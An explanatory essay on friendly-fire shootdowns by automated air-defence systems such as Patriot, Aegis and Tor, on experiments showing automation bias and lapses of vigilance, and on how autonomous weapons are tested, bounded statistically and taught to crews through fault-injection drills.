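Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

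The computer based this on how the object flew and on its failure to answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. IFF sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on board replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1. There was also an encrypted code, Mode 4.

| Stage | What went wrong | What people did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them | The battery crew had trained on threats in general, not on Iraq's or on spotting false alarms |
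| Mode 4 | The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF had lost power | The Tornado's crew had no warning of the fault, and the battery crew could not tell a broken transponder from a missile |
| Mode 1 | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded | Whether the object would have answered in that mode |
| Communications | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Which friendly aircraft were nearby |

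The Patriot seems to have had no broken part. Its Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, and its computer applied its programmed criteria. The inquiry thought those criteria should have been much tighter, so at most this was a design malfunction. The Tornado's IFF equipment probably did fail. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported no fault, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

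The battery's limited communications may have mattered more than the missing Mode 1 codes. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A complete loss of power on the Tornado could have stopped it from replying in either mode, but headquarters' picture of the airspace did not depend on one transponder.

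The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so this crew did what the army expected. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

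The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and says that people launched the missile.

### An order to get ready

The second shootdown, on 2 April 2003, came closer to an autonomous attack. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that they left the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and helped the army study these accidents.

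Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the computer needed only a ready launcher to fire, so the first one available fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched to its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it homed on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* also records his death.

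The radar reported a missile that was not there, and the seeker accepted an aircraft in its place. The director's gap in awareness was much smaller. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

The standby rule failed as a safeguard because it gave the director a second look only if he understood that bringing the launchers to "ready" would make them fire. The rule did not cause the launch, since a Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers already at "ready" would probably have fired at the false track even sooner.

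An army board recommended a reprimand for the director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley attributes this judgment to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that something was obvious once its outcome is known. The dispute is hard to settle from the public record. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot accidents and often found too little data to establish their exact causes. It also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

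### Why the crews trusted the computer

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. In early studies, Hawley found Patriot's automatic rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In its first guidance, the army told crews not to use automatic mode.

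Ballistic missiles changed that, because they arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the army came home very confident in the system despite the failure at Dhahran, and paid little attention to reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Crews qualified for duty by practising fixed drills until they could perform them correctly, but the drills did not teach them when to doubt what the screen showed.

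Hawley had warned the army about all this in a 1992 paper, so his account supports his own earlier warning, and he gives no experimental data of his own. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

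The board wanted operators to have more control over the battery, but Hawley is less hopeful that this would help. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems, and in his experience officials consider the requirement met if somebody is sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that even a well-trained crew may be unable to supervise it reliably. He still thinks automatic mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators could be overwhelmed if they tried to check each one.

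### The Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them, but their Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, showed it climbing.

The confusion may have started when the airliner's track number changed. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the fullest comparison of such accidents, the airliner's track number was first 4474. Aegis then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number another ship was using, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have found an aircraft that really was descending.

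Nobody senior checked the altitude on the display. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain decided to fire only about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The airliner had not answered his warnings, which seemed hostile, but its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the frigate's captain chose not to fire. The navy had since given its captains more freedom to shoot first.

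The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that combat stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes. Bode and Watts object that "human error" is too simple an explanation when the machine renumbers an aircraft without its users noticing. Their objection is reasonable, and so was the engineer's request years earlier for a display showing whether aircraft were climbing or descending, although the crew could have checked the correct altitude on the screen.

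The nearby frigate Sides, which had no Aegis system, received the same radar data. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The Sides was not in the gunfight, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a crew could read the data correctly in the time available.

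Too much trust in machines therefore does not easily explain what happened on the Vincennes, where the crew should have believed their screens. An instruction to be more sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews, who should have doubted theirs, but it might have made the Vincennes crew perform worse.

### The Gettysburg's broken identification system

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The ship targeted a third but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the navy's investigation.

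The Gettysburg was defending the carrier group against drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and mistook the first jet for one of the missiles. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

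The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared in the system as "unknown". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working.

That false belief changed how the crew interpreted the lack of an IFF reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working IFF gets no reply from 2 per cent of friendly aircraft and from every enemy missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, so it is strong evidence of an enemy. If the IFF is broken and gets no replies at all, silence is equally likely from both and doesn't help tell them apart. The crew's screens showed the same blank in either case, so they needed to know whether their IFF was working, which someone on board could have told them.

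After the first missile, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both launches happened within about a minute, so even an order after two minutes would have come too late for the second jet. But a weapon that keeps finding new targets could continue attacking throughout the delay.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that he had a poor picture of the situation and that his team could not help him improve it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training together, sailors' failure to challenge one another forcefully, and poor cohesion across the group. The ship had spent only seven of the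 previous 45 days with the carrier group. But the command's summary mentions none of the equipment faults. Navy officers told reporters, including The War Zone's, that the IFF software problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers, and that the navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. Because other ships shared the IFF problem, it was a common-cause failure that another crew could have met first.

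More recent losses are harder to learn from because, until fuller findings appear, outsiders cannot tell what the people who fired knew or how much a machine contributed. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down three American fighters in March 2026. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to the preliminary finding in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

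### The same gaps in other air-defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems from around the world and examined several accidents in detail. They conclude that as designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling these weapons to watching them, and were left with a role that is very small yet impossibly complex. An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to judge whether the computer's picture of the airspace is wrong.

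They say that, besides a way to stop the attack, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's conclusion. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not understand the system well enough, because he did not realise what automatic mode would do. The Tornado's attackers and the sailors on the Gettysburg mainly did not know enough about what was happening around them.

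A crew can lack accurate information, time and contact with its superiors all at once, as probably happened near Tehran on 8 January 2020. An Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops. The operators had been told that cruise missiles were on the way. They could not reach their superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar to north, so the airliner's direction of approach appeared wrong by more than 100 degrees. These explanations come from the state whose forces fired. Even if they are true, the airliner's height, speed and position in a civilian corridor should have raised doubts.

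Isolation was also important in the shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, which killed 298 people. A Buk missile system normally includes a separate radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but the launcher that fired seems to have been operating alone. Its crew probably could not see the civilian air traffic data that would have identified the airliner. Because it is unknown how much of the attack was automatic, the case is better evidence about missing information than about automation.

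Bode and Watts go further and argue that decades of such practice have led armed forces to accept very little human control as normal. Their catalogue of systems supports this better than the accidents they study. They chose those accidents for their prominence, and several involved untrained or frightened crews who might have fired with simpler equipment too. The catalogue is not limited to failures, but it records what the systems can do, which is not always how crews use them.

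### Experiments on trust

Investigators can establish what a crew believed, but they cannot repeat the accident with a different display. Psychologists can do something close to that in a simulator. Their best-studied explanation for accidents like the Tornado's is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, including watching a set of gauges. Some of the students had a computer aid that signalled when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the aid was very good but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right. On a few occasions a gauge needed attention but the aid gave no signal. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of these events, while students without it noticed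 97 per cent. On other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and about 65 per cent of the responses followed the aid.

Experience does not stop operators from trusting false warnings. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut down the engine although their other instruments showed no fire. They had said beforehand that such a warning alone would not be enough reason to do so. About two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not displayed. A weapon crew may therefore honestly but wrongly remember that everything on the screen pointed to a missile, which is a good reason to install recorders.

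Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. When Skitka and her colleagues repeated their experiment with pairs, the pairs missed about as many events as people working alone. A larger crew can also fail to catch an error, as happened on the Gettysburg with a whole room of people at their consoles.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, reports similar results from experiments closer to combat. People saw brief aerial images and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, people changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Deferring to advice on such hard images was not foolish in itself, but people had no evidence that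 this robot was reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested whether knowing more about AI protects people from relying on it too much. The study's 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, identified aircraft, sometimes received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and risked nothing by being wrong. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of short training courses, because a soldier who knows a little about a system and trusts it too much may be more dangerous than one who distrusts it.

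### Experiments on attention and skill

Automation bias can lead a crew to accept a wrong alarm. A supervisor can also fail by not noticing that anything has happened, because people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key. As he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), they missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way.

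Mackworth's volunteers had 24 double steps to find every hour. The Defense Science Board counted 60 Patriot units and nine enemy missiles in 30 days of war, or one missile for every 200 days a unit spent on watch. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot crews had loud alarms and the fear of attack to keep them awake, so Mackworth's percentages do not carry over directly. However, an alarm sounds only for what the computer has detected, so it does not help the crew catch a mistake that the computer has missed.

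A dependable machine can make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 24 people who flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched for failures in an automatic system that monitored the engines. They caught about 33 per cent of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all of them when watching the engines was their only task. People therefore seem to neglect a steady machine when they have other work, as most operators do in a battle.

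Skills can also fade when a machine does most of the work. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but still good. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews needed similar skills.

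Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a loss of skill among experienced doctors only a few months after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures performed without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, a military unit that practises only with working automation could become worse at the manual task without noticing, because its results would look fine until the automation failed.

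These experiments make Hawley's explanation of the Patriot accidents more believable, since people made the same kinds of mistake in safe conditions. But none of the experiments tested a trained missile crew under fire, and they cannot show how much of each accident was due to automation bias and how much to missing codes and broken radios.

### The flights that nobody shot at

These inquiries all began because something went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often crews fail. In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. Each flight could have passed several batteries. If every flight had passed all 60, there would have been 2.46 million chances for a battery to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and the Defense Science Board also puts the number in the millions. Patriots engaged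 all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened their areas. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles did any damage. A defender of the system could fairly say that few human institutions do so well.

Hawley calculates the rate per engagement instead of per flight. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. Both figures are correct, but one in 20,500 is more useful to a pilot who wants to know the danger of a flight, and 18 per cent to a crew about to fire. The 18 per cent is also an average across different kinds of target. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, and the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile that the board describes destroyed the Tornado. One case is far too few for an error rate, but the crew had no record of success with that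 kind of alarm to justify their trust in it.

Neither figure measures how well the operators supervised the computer, because the coalition could have lost two aircraft in 41,000 flights under either good or bad supervision. If the computer had misidentified 40 friendly aircraft as missiles during the war and crews had stopped all but two of the attacks, they would have caught 95 per cent of its mistakes. If it had misidentified only two aircraft and crews had stopped neither attack, they would have caught none.

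Records of near misses would show how often operators lose track of what a weapon is doing, but armed forces rarely publish them. Hawley heard of close calls in 1991, and says that later tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents when events didn't follow the script. An unnamed American official told reporters in December 2026 that near misses were common in the Strait of Hormuz, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The official was describing forces that have to get close to drones and missiles in flight, and none of these accounts includes a count of near misses.

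The missing number, how many wrong attacks the crews stopped, matters most to anyone who wants to remove the operator. If crews had stopped 38 out of 40, Patriots without them would have shot down 40 friendly aircraft instead of two, but if crews had stopped none, removing them would not have changed the total.

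## How testing and training produce operator knowledge

The briefing card for the fictional Lapwing munition lists the temperatures it can withstand, how often it matches the wrong transmitter and how long an operator has to cancel a dive. Testers have to measure these figures and trainers have to teach crews how to use them, because few crews will use such a weapon often enough in war to discover its faults themselves.

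### From the laboratory to ordinary crews

Developmental testing checks whether a weapon works as its designers intended, while they can still change it. Engineers might play recorded radar pulses to the Lapwing's receiver, chill it to −5 °C and time a cancel command. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can manage, with jamming, fishing boats and fatigue. This testing assesses whether the weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American campaign group. The Lapwing could recognise every pulse in the laboratory and still fail an operational test because crews confuse CANCEL with ABORT.

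A crew normally notices the conditions around it and adjusts the machine. An autonomous weapon has to do this itself, so testers have to check that it can. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that responsibility for safety shifts from users to designers, developers and testers.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the US Department of Defense's operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, also requires testers to assess how well users can predict a system's actions, whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether the instructions they are given are good enough. Testers must withhold one set of test data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to it. Each model needs a "model card" listing its abilities, limits and test results, which could supply much of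 an operator's briefing card. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the Lapwing flies 100 trials without a wrong attack. Its true rate of wrong attacks could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 100, the Lapwing would complete 100 trials without a wrong attack 37 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against that rate.

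Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
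|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a munition's failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed to about 4,700. Trials without a failure only set an upper limit on the failure rate, so a munition that has passed 30 of them may be excellent. But an army that can afford only 30 live firings cannot tell it from one that fails 5 per cent of the time.

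For the same reason, a briefing card should give the number of trials behind each figure. If the Lapwing's 96 per cent detection rate comes from finding 96 of 100 target radars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 99 per cent.

### When conditions differ from the test

The bound holds only if the trials resemble the missions. Suppose that 30 of the Lapwing's 3,000 clean trials took place in fog. The bound for fog alone is then 10 per cent. If a fifth of wartime missions are in fog, the overall bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001). If none of the trials took place in snow, they provide no bound for snow.

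Trials can also be less independent than they look. A team might fly 300 trials a day for ten days, changing the weather and decoys only between days. For a fault that depends on weather or decoys, this is closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and the bound is over 25 per cent.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The Lapwing's card lists open sea and flat coast, temperatures between −5 and 35 °C, and up to 300 transmitters in range. Larwood and colleagues suggest testing somewhat beyond the expected limits, or having the system warn its users as it nears them, though the system may have trouble detecting that it is close to a limit. They describe how to check that a domain is correct as an open research question. Designers can easily list temperature, for example, but may not know that the angle of the sun matters.

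Armed forces also use weapons in new ways on purpose. American crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense uses this case to warn that autonomous weapons will also need to be adapted to new uses, but without an operator in continuous control to work out the new technique. Testers will then have to show that the weapon can do the new job.

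Testers cannot try every combination of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action, because the guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of them. Thirteen factors with five settings each make 1.2 billion combinations, which would take almost 39 years to test at one per second. Testers can instead choose trials so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Each trial covers 78 pairs, so fewer than 100 well-chosen trials are enough. These trials would catch a fault that appears whenever there is both fog and a decoy, but they could easily miss one that also needs a low sun.

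### Simulation and analysis on paper

Simulation allows far more trials. Testers can also mix real and simulated parts, for example by flying a real Lapwing over an empty sea while a computer feeds it signals from 600 imaginary fishing boats. That would be a cheap way to get the data the card lacks for more than 300 transmitters.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, considers live tests of every combat scenario "simply not feasible". Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical tests. Without that check, a million simulated flights without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate in the simulator, but they don't limit the failure rate of the real munition. For example, the simulation can't show that the munition would attack a harbour authority's surplus military radar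 if nobody has included such a radar in it.

Analysts can find some faults without trials. In system-theoretic process analysis, they list every command that a person or computer can give, then consider what would happen if each command were missing, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or not long enough. The guidebook describes a team that did this before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, which had already passed the mandatory safety checks. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the software, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe. These were possible hazards, not observed failures, and another team might have listed different ones. But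 a dangerous handover that happens once in 500 flights could easily fail to appear in 30 test flights.

### What an update does to earlier results

When the Lapwing's software changes from version 4.2 to 4.3, its 3,000 clean trials are evidence about the old version. Some of them still apply to the new version if the change affected only the map display. If developers retrained the target recognition, nobody can be sure which ones apply. The Department of Defense's manual notes that training can produce different models from the same data, and that compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may also affect it.

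Testers usually check a software update with regression testing, in which they repeat old tests to see whether anything that used to work now fails. The average score can rise even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose version 4.2 labels 970 of 1,000 test images correctly. Version 4.3 corrects 20 of the 30 errors but gets ten other images wrong, for a score of 980. A crew that had learned the old version's mistakes now has ten new ones to learn. Testers should therefore give crews a list of the answers that changed.

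The guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that minor changes need only light testing. This works well for a map display but not for a classifier, because target recognition is itself critical. The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service. It also requires testers to automate repeat tests as far as possible and to support reverting to an earlier version.

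Systems that keep learning in the field would be even harder to test. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it useless on brown ground. Test results for such a system show only how it behaved at the time of the test. Few weapons learn this way so far, and an army can avoid the problem by switching learning off before deployment.

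### Fewer testers in Washington

Congress set up DOT&E in 1983, and part of its job is to give lawmakers a view of weapons tests independent of the services buying the weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, expecting to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the cuts left it with 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the posts by field in a table that totals only 89 before the cuts and shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had ended or merged.

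Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. One gap was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. There is no confirmed case of a defect getting through because of the cuts, though one could take years to appear.

*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports former officials' view that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run the tests. That is a fair point about crude faults, which any test team would want to fix. A second opinion matters more when the test result is ambiguous and the service wants the weapon soon. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026),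 some fast-track programmes also fall outside the office's formal mandate, and staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests.

The public can also see less of the results. The office has taken its reports off its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is real, but the removal covers reports that had been public for years, which adversaries could already have copied. The removal mainly affects outside researchers and taxpayers, and it may also make it harder for allied crews to learn of faults in the weapons they share with American forces.

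DOT&E also wants to greatly reduce, or even end, the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. This should reveal faults while they are cheap to fix. GAO has similarly recommended involving testers earlier and collecting users' comments continuously. The Navy rejected a recommendation to make users' comments a formal part of its test plans, saying its policy already covered consultation with the fleet, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Merging the tests also has a drawback, because people who have helped shape a weapon for years may judge it less strictly in the final tests.

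### The British gap

Britain divides the work differently, with equipment authorities certifying that a machine is safe to operate and training authorities making sure that people can operate it safely. Similarly, a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues find that neither authority can vouch for software that makes the operator's decisions. Equipment authorities cannot assess such unpredictable behaviour with their usual software standards, and training authorities know how to train people but not how to check training data. The researchers propose a further certificate, for a system that is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect that some systems will never receive it.

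Twenty interviews with people from the defence ministry and industry suggest that confusion between automated and autonomous functions starts early. Most of those interviewed mixed up the two, even though they knew weapons such as Phalanx in detail. In November 2024, after these interviews, the ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that covers each stage of a system's life, including testing. The ministry still needs people who can do the work the directive requires.

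### Revising drones at the front

In Ukraine, much of the testing happens in combat. Drone crews report problems directly to manufacturers, who may change a radio or software within weeks because the enemy's jamming changes just as fast. No test range can fully reproduce that jamming, and a long test programme could also lead to deaths if it delayed a drone that worked. GAO wants American programmes to arrange for manufacturers to hear from users too.

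But fast revision leaves little time to learn about rare errors. Suppose one software version flies 200 missions before the next replaces it. Even if none of those missions involves a wrong attack, the version's true rate of wrong attacks could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Several versions may be in use at once, so crews can't safely assume that a neighbouring unit's experience applies to their own drones.

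Combat also produces a biased record. Ukraine awards units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The videos are good evidence of which drones hit tanks, but they show very little about what happened to the other drones. A drone that loses contact and disappears may have crashed, run out of power or attacked the wrong target, such as a tractor. Rapid revision therefore helps drones reach their targets more often, but it reveals little about how often they attack the wrong thing.

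Combat trials also put bystanders at risk. The Insider described the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia as experimental. If that is right, Russia exposed the city's residents to a test that a range safety officer would not have allowed.

### Drills in which the machine is wrong

Crews practise starting the weapon, loading settings, following the steps of an engagement and making the weapon safe afterwards. They need these drills so that they don't have to search for the stop command while the weapon is diving. But crews can perform a drill perfectly without learning when to doubt what the screen shows, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

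In most drills, the alarm is real because the instructor wants the crew to practise shooting. A crew that has seen 50 alarms, all real, has good reason to expect the next one to be real too. If it is then posted to an air-defence site where one track in 1,000 is hostile and ten out of 11 alarms are false, that expectation will usually be wrong because the training had the wrong mix of targets.

Instructors can correct this by inserting faults without warning. They can base many of these faults on past accidents, for example by switching off the identification system but leaving the screen unchanged, giving an airliner's track number to another aircraft, making radar interference appear as a ballistic missile track, or loading the previous day's target profile. The instructors then record whether the crew noticed the fault, how long it took and what they checked.

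Some exercises should also include cases where the machine looks wrong but is right, since the crew of the Vincennes needed to believe their display. Suppose a session has 30 real alarms and ten false ones. A crew that rejects nine of the false alarms but also 15 of the real ones has only learned to distrust the machine. To do well, it must accept most of the real alarms while rejecting the false ones.

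Some experimental evidence supports this kind of training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. The experiment was small and nobody was in danger, but the result fits the earlier finding that people watch a machine more closely when its reliability varies.

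Faults have to be more common in training than in service, or crews would hardly ever practise handling them. Instructors should therefore also tell crews the real rate. Practice can continue on duty, as it does at airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then displays a notice that it was a test. Before anyone tried this with an armed battery, it would need a reliable safeguard to keep the exercise from causing a real launch.

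### What skilled operators cost

Staffing one console day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If they spend a tenth of their time on fault exercises, it takes 4.7 people, before allowing for leave or illness. The army also needs instructors and a simulator that runs the same software version as the weapon. Soldiers often move to a new post after two or three years, when they have only just learned where the weapon goes wrong.

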